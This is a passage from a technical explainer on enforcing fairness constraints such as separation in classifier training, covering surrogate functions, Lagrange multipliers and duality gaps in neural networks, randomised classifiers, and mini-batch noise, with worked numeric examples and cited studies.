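The linear surrogate has a slope of 1 at both ends, so either case can occur. The ReLU and the log-sigmoid difference are flat at the bottom, so only the second can. For false positive rates, their threshold is also at least the share of people who are negatives in group B. This is because p₀μ₀ includes that share times the mean for group B's negatives, and the difference in the denominator is no larger than that mean. If 35% of people are negatives in group B, any multiplier below 0.35 avoids this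 failure, whatever the features are. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid sum always avoid it because their surrogate gaps cannot go below −1.

### When the network learns its features

In logistic regression the features are fixed, so one can calculate the threshold λ* before training. A network learns its features, and it can learn ones that make λ* very low.

Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero for every positive and a number above zero for some of group A's negatives. Then μ₁ = 0, so the linear surrogate's threshold is zero and any multiplier is too large. Ordinary training could easily produce a unit like this, because identifying those negatives helps prediction. Giving the unit a very large negative weight doesn't increase the prediction loss, and it can make the penalty arbitrarily low. But it may not narrow the true gap at all, because if those people already scored −5, moving them to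 −5,000 changes no decisions.

Song and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite direction, by asking what a completely flexible model would do with the linear surrogate. They again consider equal selection rates, with the penalty written as λ times the covariance between group and raw score. Let η be the probability that a person with given features is positive, α the probability that such a person belongs to group A, and p group A's share of the population. The best predicted probability for that person is

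η − λ(α − p).

If this is below 0 or above 1, no finite score is best and the objective has no minimum. For example, with p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and η = 0.04, λ must be below 0.04/0.4 = 0.1, and if η is 0.004, the limit is 0.01. The safe range for λ shrinks as the features become more informative. A photograph usually shows both a person's sex and whether they are smiling, so almost no value of λ may be safe.

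A multiplier λ that is too large can also widen the gap between groups. Song and colleagues trained a support vector machine to predict serious delinquency among 150,000 borrowers and compared true positive rates for people under 25 with those for everyone else. The gap was 0.127 without a penalty and 0.0015 at λ = 0.9, but 0.489 at λ = 2, nearly four times the original gap.

### Tests on faces and reviews

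Bendekgey and Sudderth tested the surrogates on five datasets, using logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS. The ReLU surrogate degenerated on COMPAS when they penalised the gap in false positive rates. The failure began at about the multiplier that the theorem predicts, as it did with the linear surrogate on Adult.

The other three datasets required deep networks:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. A large image network, starting from random weights, predicted whether each person was smiling, and the protected attribute was sex.
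- Faces of the World poses the same task with other photographs, and the network was already pre-trained.
- In the Yelp data, the language model BERT, also pre-trained, predicted from the text of a review whether it gave at least four stars. The protected attribute was the reviewer's gender, inferred from their first name.

On CelebA the linear surrogate degenerated almost immediately, with mean log-likelihoods about 1,000 times worse than those of its competitors. It did less damage on the other two datasets. Bendekgey and Sudderth conjecture that pre-training protects a network from learning features that reduce the penalty but don't help with the prediction task. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not train the same network on the same data with and without pre-training, and the datasets differ in other ways too.

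The log-sigmoid difference never degenerated, although its slopes at extreme scores are the same as the ReLU's. Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute this to its smoothness. The ReLU has a corner at zero, and in their additional experiments non-smooth surrogates took about ten times as long to converge. The log-sigmoid sum was stable but gave worse likelihoods, probably because it penalises confident predictions. If every negative in both groups has a raw score of −3, the true gap is zero but the log-sigmoid sum is 3.5. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the larger datasets, which Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute to additional local minima.

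These results are good evidence against the linear surrogate in networks that learn their features from scratch, but weaker evidence about separation. Bendekgey and Sudderth compared error rates on only one of the three network datasets, CelebA, and there they penalised only the false positive rate. The other network tests concerned selection rates.

### Equal losses

For false positive rates, the log-sigmoid difference is the difference between the groups' average logistic losses on negatives, because log(1 + e^f) is exactly the logistic loss of a negative. Adding it to the objective with a multiplier λ reweights the training data. Positives keep a weight of 1, group A's negatives get 1 + λ/p(A,0), and group B's negatives get 1 − λ/p(B,0), where p(A,0) and p(B,0) are the shares of the data made up of each group's negatives. If these shares are 0.40 and 0.35, λ = 0.1 gives weights of 1.25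 and 0.71. If λ exceeds 0.35, group B's negatives have a negative weight, and the objective improves when the model gets them wrong.

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, penalise absolute differences in loss instead. For each true outcome, they compare each group's average loss with the average for everyone with that outcome. Absolute values cannot be negative, so this objective can't fall to minus infinity. With two outcomes, the penalty covers both error rates. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) uses the same differences as a stand-in for separation.

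Shen and colleagues argue that the average loss on positives approximates the negative log of the true positive rate, so groups with equal losses have roughly equal true positive rates. The approximation can be poor. Suppose two positives in group A both have a predicted probability of 0.6, and two in group B have 0.9 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the true positive rate is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Equal losses therefore don't imply separation, even if the groups' losses are exactly equal for both outcomes. The penalty can still help. When used in classifying the sentiment of tweets, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 40 to 11 percentage points.

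### Matching whole distributions

All of these criteria compare one average per group, and groups with equal averages can still have unequal error rates. An alternative is to compare the groups' entire score distributions, separately for negatives and for positives.

The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that the scores in one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's. For predicted probabilities, the distance among negatives equals the average absolute gap in false positive rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The sigmoid surrogate averages the signed gap instead, so opposite gaps at different thresholds can cancel. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in group A and 0.4 and 0.4 in group B, the sigmoid surrogate is 0 and the earth mover's distance is 0.2.

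Maximum mean discrepancy, which Google's MinDiff method uses as a penalty, compares how similar scores are within groups and between them. With k(r, s) as a measure of the similarity of two scores, its square is

E[k(R, R′)] + E[k(S, S′)] − 2E[k(R, S)],

where R and R′ are random scores from group A, and S and S′ are random scores from group B. With a Gaussian k, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two scores move apart, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. With k(r, s) = rs it is just the squared difference in means, which brings back the linear surrogate.

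If the earth mover's distance between the groups' score distributions is zero for both positives and negatives, separation holds at every threshold. The same is true of the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel k. Many penalties instead compare the scores of everyone in each group regardless of outcome, and a penalty of zero then implies independence rather than separation.

A small distance, unlike a distance of zero, does not guarantee similar error rates. If all of group A's negatives have a predicted probability of 0.51 and all of group B's have 0.49, the earth mover's distance is only 0.02, but the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 are 1 and 0. Training rarely brings the distance to exactly zero, so one still has to measure the error rates at the threshold the decision maker will use. Matching the whole distribution may also reduce accuracy by equalising error rates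 at thresholds that nobody uses.

Measures of dependence also differ in what they guarantee. Zero covariance between score and group, given the outcome, implies only that the groups have equal mean scores for each outcome. Separation holds at every threshold if the mutual information between score and group, given the outcome, is zero. A small mutual information also limits the gap in error rates, whereas a small earth mover's distance does not. If q is group A's share of the negatives, and I is the mutual information between score and group among the negatives, in nats, then the gap in false positive rates at any threshold is at most √(I / [2q(1 − q)]). When the negatives are split equally between the groups, I = 0.00125 guarantees a gap of at most 0.05.

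The mutual information I is hard to estimate from data. For yes-or-no predictions, it can be estimated by counting, but the gradient is then zero again. For continuous scores, one has to estimate their distribution in each group. Using average predicted probabilities, as Kamishima and colleagues did for independence, makes the calculation easy, but a value of zero then means only that those averages are equal. Bendekgey and Sudderth add that mutual information is not a sum over individual people, so a small random batch of data does not give an unbiased estimate of it the way it does for their surrogates.

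### Closer approximations of the step

The remaining option is to make the surrogate resemble the step more closely. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) puts the ReLU inside an S-shaped function, tanh(c × max(0, f)), so that the output levels off at high scores. Yao and colleagues steepen the sigmoid to σ(αf), with α above 1. In their tests with linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, the steeper sigmoid brought selection rates closer together than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates did, and its results varied less between runs.

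A steep sigmoid also gives a usable guarantee. If the surrogate is within γ of 0 or 1 for everyone, on the correct side of the threshold, then each group's average is within γ of its true rate. A surrogate gap of at most ε therefore means a true gap of at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues state a tighter limit of ε/2 + γ, and Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state ε + γ. Both limits are too small. If the surrogate is 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B, then ε = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, but the true gap is 1.

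A steeper sigmoid has smaller gradients except near the threshold. At a raw score of 1, the slope is 0.2 for the ordinary sigmoid and 0.0005 with α = 10, so only people very close to the threshold have much influence on the penalty's gradient.

The surrogate in *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) is 0 for raw scores up to zero, rises in a straight line to 1 at a small value τ, and stays at 1 above that. It differs from the step function only for people with scores between 0 and τ. If 4% of group A and 1% of group B are in that band, the surrogate gap is within 0.04 of the true one. The surrogate has a nonzero gradient only in that band.

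Kim and colleagues prove that as the training data grow and τ shrinks, a model that meets the surrogate constraint comes to meet the true one, provided that scores aren't concentrated just above the threshold. Their theorem covers deep ReLU networks, unlike the guarantees for logistic regression. But the error shrinks slowly when there are many features. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, it shrinks as n^(−s/(2s + d)) for n people, d features and a target function of smoothness s. With s = 2 and d = 20, a thousand times as much data reduces the error by less than half. The part of the theorem about prediction loss also assumes that training finds the best permitted network, which gradient descent may not do.

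Kim and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and compared surrogates at similar levels of accuracy. The table gives the gap in selection rates on test data.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Linear | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 + r) | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| SLIDE | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

SLIDE had the smallest gap on every dataset, but the differences are small. The covariance is proportional to the difference in means, so the top two rows should be about the same, but on Bank they differ by 0.013, which is more than SLIDE's lead over the hinge on any dataset. Kim and colleagues did not test separation, although their definition of the constraint extends to it.

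Khatti and colleagues combine a close approximation with a hard constraint instead of a penalty. Their main surrogate is a straight ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners, and they also test the sigmoid. The constraint requires each group's selection rate to be at least δ times the other's. They used a network with two hidden layers for Adult and a linear model for Law, a dataset of law students.

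Models trained with the sigmoid fell well short of the requested ratio when it was not steepened. When both surrogates were made 50 times steeper, the models' ratios closely matched the requested ones on the training data, and Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data. They did not find the steeper surrogates harder to train. When they used a penalty instead of a constraint, increasing its weight did not always make the selection rates on Law more equal. The hard constraint avoids tuning this weight, but one run on Adult with the rounded ramp took over six hours on a laptop, compared with two and a half for the covariance.

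A classifier can be useless even when it does satisfy the constraint. On Adult, requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 gave an accuracy of 81.4%. Adding a second constraint, which Khatti and colleagues call equal impact, reduced this to 75.7%, while predicting a low income for everyone would give 75.6%. The accuracies by sex, 69.3% for men and 88.8% for women, are also almost exactly what that constant prediction would give. A classifier that flags nobody satisfies both separation and the ratio constraint, since zero is at least 0.8 times zero. A surrogate that follows the true rates more closely also reproduces this solution more closely.

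## What happens to Lagrange multipliers when the model is not convex?

A surrogate gives the constraint a usable gradient, but one still has to decide how heavily the constraint should count against the loss. A Lagrange multiplier λ settles this during training. With a single constraint, the Lagrangian is

L = loss + λ × (gap − limit), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier rises when the fairness gap exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, when the fairness gap is below the limit. The duality gap is zero for logistic regression with linear constraints, but is not guaranteed to be zero for a neural network.

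### Two orders of play

The Lagrangian L describes a game between a model player, who tries to minimise L by choosing a model, and a multiplier player, who tries to maximise L by choosing λ.

Suppose the model player goes first. The multiplier player can answer any violation with an enormous λ, so the model player should choose the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraints. This order is the constrained problem. If the multiplier player goes first, the model player only has to minimise a loss with a fixed penalty weight, which is ordinary training. This order is the dual problem, the one that algorithms are designed to solve. Going second is never a disadvantage, so the dual problem's value is never above the constrained problem's, and the difference between them is called the duality gap.

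Suppose there are only three models to choose from, and the limit on the separation gap is 0.05.

| | Loss | Separation gap | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 0.4 | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| Model 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Model 3 is the best permitted model, with a loss of 0.19, but it doesn't minimise L for any multiplier λ. Model 1 has the lowest L when λ is below 0.5, and Model 2 has the lowest when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.5 they tie at 0.175, which is the most the multiplier player can secure, so the duality gap is 0.19 − 0.175 = 0.015. Minimising the loss with a fixed penalty weight wouldn't select Model 3 either, because for any λ the penalised loss differs from L only by a constant.

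Training with a multiplier never settles on one model in this example. Suppose that λ is 0.48 and changes after each round by the gap minus 0.05. Training selects Model 1, whose gap is 0.15 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.63. It then selects Model 2 three times, and λ falls to 0.58, 0.53 and 0.48, where the cycle starts again. Smaller steps would make λ swing less, but training would still switch between the same two models.

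Over the cycle, training selects Model 1 a quarter of the time. A randomised classifier that uses Model 1 for a random 25% of decisions and Model 2 for the rest has a gap of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 and a loss of 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.175. It meets the limit with a lower loss than Model 3, and the duality gap disappears.

If the loss and the gap were convex functions of the weights, the lottery would be unnecessary. Averaging the weights of Models 1 and 2 in the lottery's proportions would give a single model with a loss of at most 0.175 and a gap of at most 0.05. This model would do as well as the mixture, so the two orders of play would agree. (The general theorem also needs some model whose gap is strictly below the limit.) Averaging the weights of two neural networks can ruin the predictions, as in the earlier example where the midpoint of two good networks gave everyone the same score.

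The multiplier also measures how sensitive the loss is to the limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the mixture's loss by 0.005, which is λ times the change in the limit. The larger the multiplier, the more a small tightening of the limit raises the loss.

### The reductions method

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) optimise over mixtures of models from the start. Their model player chooses a probability for every model in a class. A mixture's error rates are averages weighted by these probabilities, so the Lagrangian is linear in the probabilities for any kind of model, including neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues also cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B. The game then has the same value whichever player moves first.

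Once the multipliers are fixed, some single model is always a best reply. To find it, one gives each person a cost for being flagged and a cost for being cleared. Clearing a positive costs 1 and clearing a negative costs nothing. For separation, flagging someone in group g with true outcome y costs

1[y = 0] + λ(g,y)/p(g,y) − [λ(A,y) + λ(B,y)]/p(y).

The first term is 1 for negatives and 0 for positives. Here p(g,y) is the share of the data that is in group g and has outcome y, and p(y) is the share of all the data with outcome y. The multiplier λ(g,y) is positive if the group's rate is too high compared with the overall rate, and negative if it is too low.

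In the table that opened the discussion of separation, group A had 800 negatives and group B had 400, out of 1,500 people. The false positive rate was 0.20 in group B and 0.13 overall. A multiplier of 0.1 on group B's negatives raises the loss for flagging one of them to 1 + 0.1/0.267 − 0.1/0.8 = 1.25, and lowers the loss for flagging one of group A's to 0.875. Any learner that accepts weighted examples can use these losses. If the multiplier exceeds 0.8, the loss for flagging group A's negatives is below zero, so flagging them reduces the learner's total loss.

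In each round of the algorithm, the multiplier player shifts weight towards the constraints that earlier models violated, and the model player trains a new model in response. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing from its average choice so far. It outputs an equal mixture of all the trained models. Apart from sampling error, the mixture's error rate is within 2ν of the best permitted mixture's, and the mixture exceeds each constraint's limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

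With two groups, the algorithm needs at most 16B² ln(9)/ν² rounds, which is about 35 million for B = 10 and ν = 0.01. Even then, the guarantee allows a limit to be exceeded by 0.10. Actual runs can stop much earlier because the algorithm checks after each round whether it has reached ν, but with a neural network each round requires another training run.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee assumes a learner that finds the model with the lowest weighted error in the whole class, which is hard even for linear classifiers. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used standard implementations of logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead. The theorem would apply to neural networks only if training could bring them close to the lowest possible weighted error.

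The tests covered independence and separation on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a dataset of law students and a Dutch census. The method greatly reduced the violations with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rose most in relative terms. None of the tests used a neural network.

For users who need a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one for each point on a grid of multipliers and choosing the best. With two groups, separation needs a two-dimensional grid, and grid search did about as well as the mixture on test data. With four groups, the grid has six dimensions, which they consider prohibitive in computation. Grid search also cannot find a model like Model 3, however fine the grid. In the example, it would return Model 2, with a loss of 0.20.

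### Surrogates for one player, true rates for the other

A second problem is that gradient descent needs a surrogate for the true fairness gap, and the two can differ. Suppose the limit is 0.05, the surrogate gap is 0.02 and the true gap is 0.12. If we update λ using the surrogate gap, λ falls even though the model violates the limit.

In Cotter and colleagues' proxy-Lagrangian, the model player minimises the loss plus λ times the surrogate gap, because it needs a gradient. The multiplier player adjusts λ using the true gap, which it only has to measure. In the example, λ therefore keeps rising until the actual error rates meet the limit. SearchFair splits the roles of the surrogate and true gaps in a similar way for convex models.

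The two players now have different payoffs, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss and the usual theory of such games doesn't apply. The multiplier player has to meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means that, in hindsight, it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one choice with some other choice. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* that the resulting mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints, but that the guarantee about its loss refers only to the surrogate problem. A surrogate that overstates the gap may therefore lead to a classifier that is fair by the true rates but less accurate than it needs to be.

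### Deciding people's cases by lot

Both methods return a randomised classifier, which satisfies the limit only if one of its models is drawn again for each decision. If a hospital instead draws one of the two models in the example and uses it for a year, there is a 25% chance that the gap will be 0.20 for the whole year.

Two people with identical records can then receive different answers. A rejected loan applicant could apply again and hope for a better random draw, and an honest explanation of the rejection would have to mention the draw. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that randomising makes decisions harder to explain and requires storing an ever-growing collection of models.

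The storage problem can be partly solved. After training, a linear programme can find the best probabilities for the stored models, and at most one more model than the number of binding constraints has to be kept. For separation between two groups, three models are enough. A weighted vote can't replace the lottery, because with weights of 25 and 75, Model 2 always wins, and its loss is 0.20.

A mixture of models can also satisfy separation when none of the individual models does. If one model has a gap of 0.20 in favour of group A and another has the same gap in favour of group B, using each half the time gives a gap of zero, even though every decision still comes from a model that treats the groups unequally.

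The lottery affects only the people on whom the models disagree. A fixed threshold is also arbitrary for someone who scores 0.499 instead of 0.501, but it is consistent and the person can challenge it. The objection to the lottery is weakest where people already accept random selection, as in choosing tax returns to audit. In a court or a hospital, avoiding the lottery seems well worth an extra loss of 0.015. It then matters whether training with multipliers can produce a single good model.

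### When the class of models is rich

Chamon and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible class of models has almost no duality gap. Their argument starts with the set of all functions of the features. Suppose one feature is blood pressure, measured to many decimal places, and the last two digits have nothing to do with group or outcome. One function in this set applies Model 1 to everyone whose last two digits are below 25, and Model 2 to everyone else. It has the same loss (0.175) and gap (0.05) as the mixture, without a lottery.

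Splicing functions together like this closes the duality gap, even if the losses and constraints are not convex. Chamon and colleagues' proof requires that the features have a continuous distribution given the outcome, so that no exact combination of features has positive probability, and that the set of functions include every such splice. Neither condition is necessary if the losses are convex functions of the model's output.

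A network cannot represent every function, but a large one can come close. Let P be the lowest loss under the constraints for the networks in the class, and D the value of the dual problem. Chamon and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ P − D ≤ (1 + ‖μ‖) M ν.

Here M limits how fast the losses can change as the model's output changes. The number ν limits how far, on average, any weighted average of the models' outputs can be from the closest model in the class. The norm ‖μ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem over functions. If M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ‖μ‖ = 0.5, the duality gap is at most 0.015. In a class of three models, ν would be large, since a weighted average of Models 1 and 2 need not resemble any of the three.

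The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The losses must be bounded and must not jump. This excludes the true error rates, so the constraint needs a surrogate. A steeper sigmoid follows the true rates more closely but increases M in proportion.
- Some model must meet every limit with a margin ξ left over after subtracting Mν. This keeps the multipliers finite, because their sum is at most the largest possible loss divided by ξ.
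- Averages over the training data must be close to population averages for every model in the class.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy for separation, because a constant classifier has no gap between groups, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With a limit of 0.05 and Mν = 0.01, the margin is 0.04. If the loss never exceeds 1, the multipliers could sum to 25, and the bound on the duality gap would be 26 × 0.01 = 0.26. ν is also hard to determine for an actual network, so one can rarely calculate the bound.

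Even if the duality gap were zero, two problems would remain. The first is minimising the Lagrangian. In every round, Chamon and colleagues' algorithm needs a network whose Lagrangian is within a small amount ρ of the lowest possible value. They cite evidence that gradient descent often finds good networks, but their theorem relies on the unproven assumption that the algorithm finds one this close to the minimum.

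Second, the bound applies to the value of the problem, not the model that training produces. In the three-model example, Models 1 and 2 both attain the dual value of 0.175, but Model 1 has four times the permitted gap. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that the final model may be neither near-optimal nor close to meeting the constraints. To guarantee both, they too draw at random from all the models produced during training.

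Their fairness experiment uses logistic regression to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data. The constraint is a one-sided form of independence: the share of each racial group predicted to reoffend may exceed the overall share by at most one percentage point. Without the constraint, the model predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants and 24.1% of white defendants. With the constraint, it predicted reoffending for 39.8% of white defendants, and the share for African-American defendants was 1.5 points above the overall share. Accuracy stayed close to the original 68.5%.

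However, the constraint did not achieve separation. The original model had missed a disproportionate number of white reoffenders, and the constrained model missed a disproportionate number of African-American reoffenders instead.

### Does the final model meet the limit?

Elenter and colleagues studied the final model directly, training a two-layer network with 64 hidden units on COMPAS. Their constraints required counterfactual fairness, meaning that changing only the recorded gender or race should barely change the predicted probabilities. Accuracy had settled by about halfway through training, but the network kept alternating between satisfying and violating the constraints. Each constraint but one was violated in 30–45% of the later iterations, and at least one was violated in 85% of them. Stopping at an arbitrary point would probably have produced a network that violated some constraint.

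The violations were small, though. The final network and the randomised classifier always violated the constraints by similar amounts, and their accuracy was similar. When Elenter and colleagues made the model more flexible, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten.

Their theorem explains why flexibility can help. If the loss is strongly convex in the model's output and the constraints are convex in it, then for each value of λ exactly one function minimises the Lagrangian. As λ changes, this function changes gradually, so there is no jump like the one from Model 1 to Model 2. A network that approximates these functions well can only jump a little. With optimal multipliers λ, the network's constraint values differ from those of the best permitted function by at most

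M [1 + κ₁κ₀(1 + Δ)] √(2m (Mν/μ₀)(1 + ‖λ‖)).

Here m is the number of constraints, μ₀ measures how strongly convex the loss is, and Δ is the larger of two multiplier sums, one for the network and one for the functions. The condition numbers κ₀ and κ₁ describe how sensitive the problem is, and both are at least 1.

The square root makes this bound much weaker than the one on the duality gap. Suppose there is one constraint, with M, μ₀ and both condition numbers equal to 1, and that ν is 0.01 and both multiplier sums are 0.5, as before. The duality gap is then at most 0.015, but the violation could be as large as 0.43. Guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.05 would require ν to be about 75 times smaller.

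The assumptions also restrict which forms of separation the theorem covers. A limit on the difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities, for each true outcome, is convex in the model's output, but a limit on the difference in error rates is not, nor is one that uses a steep sigmoid. The theorem therefore covers a version of separation that can hold while the error rates differ widely. It also requires the constraints to be independent of each other near the solution, and it does not account for sampling error.

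### Adding a squared penalty

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, change the Lagrangian instead of making the model richer. Writing v for the gap minus the limit, their augmented Lagrangian is

- loss + λv + αv², if v ≥ −λ/(2α)
- loss − λ²/(4α), if v is lower than that.

The squared term penalises large violations heavily, and the second line caps the reward for being under the limit. Both effects favour Model 3. At λ = 0.5 and α = 10, the penalties raise Model 1's value from 0.10 to 0.40. Model 2's reward falls from 0.025 to 0.006, so its value is 0.194. Model 3 stays at 0.19, which is now the lowest value, and the duality gap is zero.

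Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap vanishes in general, even without convexity or a rich class of models. If the minimisation in each round becomes exact in the limit and the multipliers stay bounded, the models themselves approach both the permitted region and the lowest loss achievable within it, so no lottery over models is needed.

Their conditions are stricter for a network than they look. The first theorem requires a bounded set of weights with low loss and at most small constraint violations. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change any prediction. Repeating this makes the incoming weights grow without limit, so the condition fails unless one restricts the size of the weights.

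Boero and colleagues also assume, to prove that finite multipliers exist, that the losses are smooth and that the Lagrangian at the solution curves upwards in every direction the constraints allow. An overparameterised model typically has curves of equally good weights, and the Lagrangian does not curve upwards along them.

The algorithm must still find a near-global minimum in each round. In the example, Model 3 beats Model 2 by only 0.004, and gradient descent that reaches Model 2 might well stay there.

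Boero and colleagues again used COMPAS with counterfactual constraints, and compared the final models of the two methods. With the ordinary Lagrangian, 7.6% of predictions changed when they flipped the defendant's gender. With the augmented Lagrangian, 1.5% changed, and accuracy was slightly higher. The multipliers also oscillated less. Randomising over the models from the ordinary method gave results comparable to those of the augmented method, which suggests that the ordinary method had done worse because only its final model was used.

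Both methods used the same settings, including the step size for the multipliers, so separate tuning might have narrowed the difference. A model that ignores gender can still violate separation between men and women through other features.

### Requiring exact equality

Exact separation sets the limit on the gap to zero, which no model can meet with room to spare, so the bounds of Chamon and Elenter and their colleagues no longer apply. Requiring the squared gap to be at most zero doesn't help. Suppose that near zero the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of gap g. With a multiplier λ, minimising −0.5g + λg² gives g = 0.25/λ, which is 0.05 at λ = 5 and 0.001 at λ = 250, but no finite λ brings the gap to zero.

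Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, keep the equality as it is and let its multiplier be positive or negative. Their bound on the duality gap is

(1 + ‖γ‖) Lν + L Lθ R(ν).

The first term resembles the earlier bound, with L in place of M and γ for the multipliers. The second term is new, and is needed because an equality constraint leaves no room for the network's approximation error. Under an inequality, one can allow for that error by aiming slightly inside the limit. Under an equality, a network that narrowly misses the target has to move to weights that meet it exactly. R(ν) is the greatest distance it might have to move, and Lθ limits how fast the predictions change as the weights change. If L = 1, Lθ = 10 and R(ν) = 0.01, the second term adds 0.1 to the bound.

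The theorem also requires that small gaps in either direction be achievable. For separation, some models must slightly favour group A and others group B, in every combination across the two error rates.

Barthakur and Chamon compared exact and approximate independence on 6,172 COMPAS defendants, using logistic regression, a sigmoid surrogate and ten random splits. The equality constraint gave the smallest differences in selection rates between racial groups, though an inequality constraint with a tolerance of 0.0001 gave about the same result. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. They also required every group to have a specified selection rate. A rate of 0.5 gave the same test accuracy as independence alone, but rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced classifiers that made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

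These data do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Barthakur and Chamon converted every feature into categories, which allows at most 4,320 combinations. The proof, like the one for non-convex losses above, needs a continuous distribution because it splices functions together using spare decimal places, which these data don't have. The experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

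### A guarantee that includes the training

These results for networks all assume that some procedure finds a near-minimiser. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, remove that assumption for one kind of network. They prove that, if the network is wide enough, stochastic gradient descent reaches a solution that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints. Their framework covers equal opportunity, among other constraints. Like Cotter and colleagues, they use convex surrogates only to update the model.

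The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Training changes only the weights going into the units. The outgoing weights stay at their random initial values of 1 or −1, and the network divides the sum of the units' outputs by √m. If a step takes the trained weights more than a fixed distance D from their starting point, the algorithm moves them back within that distance.

With a million units and D = 10, a typical unit's weight vector, which starts with a length of about 1, can move by only 10/√1,000,000 = 0.01. Hardly any unit then switches between zero and positive output for a given person, and as long as none does, the network's output is linear in the weights. With convex surrogates, the training problem is therefore almost convex, and the methods for linear models work again. The output can still change a great deal, because a million small changes add up.

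This also limits how far the result applies to the networks people use. Since each unit barely changes, the hidden features stay close to their random starting values, and the model behaves much like a linear classifier on a very large set of fixed features. Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to deeper networks, or to networks that learn new features from photographs or text.

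## How are the constraints enforced when training uses small batches?

The theory of Lagrange multipliers mostly assumes that the algorithm can measure the fairness gap exactly at every step. In practice, a network adjusts its weights after each mini-batch, a random sample of perhaps 32 to 1,000 people. This works well for a loss, which is an average over people. Estimates of the loss from single batches are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel over successive batches. But the errors in a separation gap, which compares rates within small parts of the data, need not cancel.

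### Empty cells and noisy gaps

Separation between two groups involves four cells: the positives and the negatives in each group. Suppose group B's positives make up 1% of the data. A batch of 128 contains 1.28 of them on average, and about 28% of batches (0.99¹²⁸) contain none, which leaves the group's true positive rate undefined. Another 36% contain exactly one, so the measured rate is either 0 or 1.

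Even with more people in each cell, the measured gap is noisy. Suppose a batch contains ten positives from each group, and the true positive rate is 0.7 in both. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.20. Positive and negative gaps cancel out on average, but the constraint usually limits the absolute gap, which averages about 0.16 even though the real gap is zero. Reducing that average to 0.02 would take about 670 positives per group.

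This noise biases the multiplier λ upward. With a limit of 0.05 and a classifier that already satisfies separation, updates based on each batch's absolute gap still raise λ by an average of 0.11 times the step size per step. Replacing |gap| ≤ 0.05 with two constraints, gap ≤ 0.05 and −gap ≤ 0.05, each with its own multiplier, largely avoids this. Each update is then linear in the gap, so the noise averages out, except for a small upward bias when a multiplier is at zero and can't go lower.

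Any curved function of the gap has a similar bias. The squared gap in the example averages 0.042 instead of zero. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, calculate the bias for a method that passes each constraint through a convex curve before adding it to the loss. The bias is at most V/(2Bp), where V is the variance of the constraint function from one person to the next, B is the batch size, and a smaller p makes the curve bend more sharply. Doubling the batch halves this limit. The classical version of the method lets p shrink towards zero, which would make the bias grow without limit, so they keep p above a floor. The bias always makes the constraint stricter, so a model that meets the stricter constraint also meets the original one, but it may be less accurate than necessary.

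### Stratified batches and whole-data counts

Empty cells are the easier problem to fix. A stratified batch contains a fixed number of people from each cell. This batch doesn't resemble the population, so the loss needs reweighting. If a cell holds 1% of the data and 25% of the batch, each of its members gets a weight of 0.04. Another option is to compute the loss on an ordinary batch and the constraint on a stratified one. Separation requires stratifying by cell, not just by group, because a sample of 50 people from a group that is one-fifth positive contains only about ten positives.

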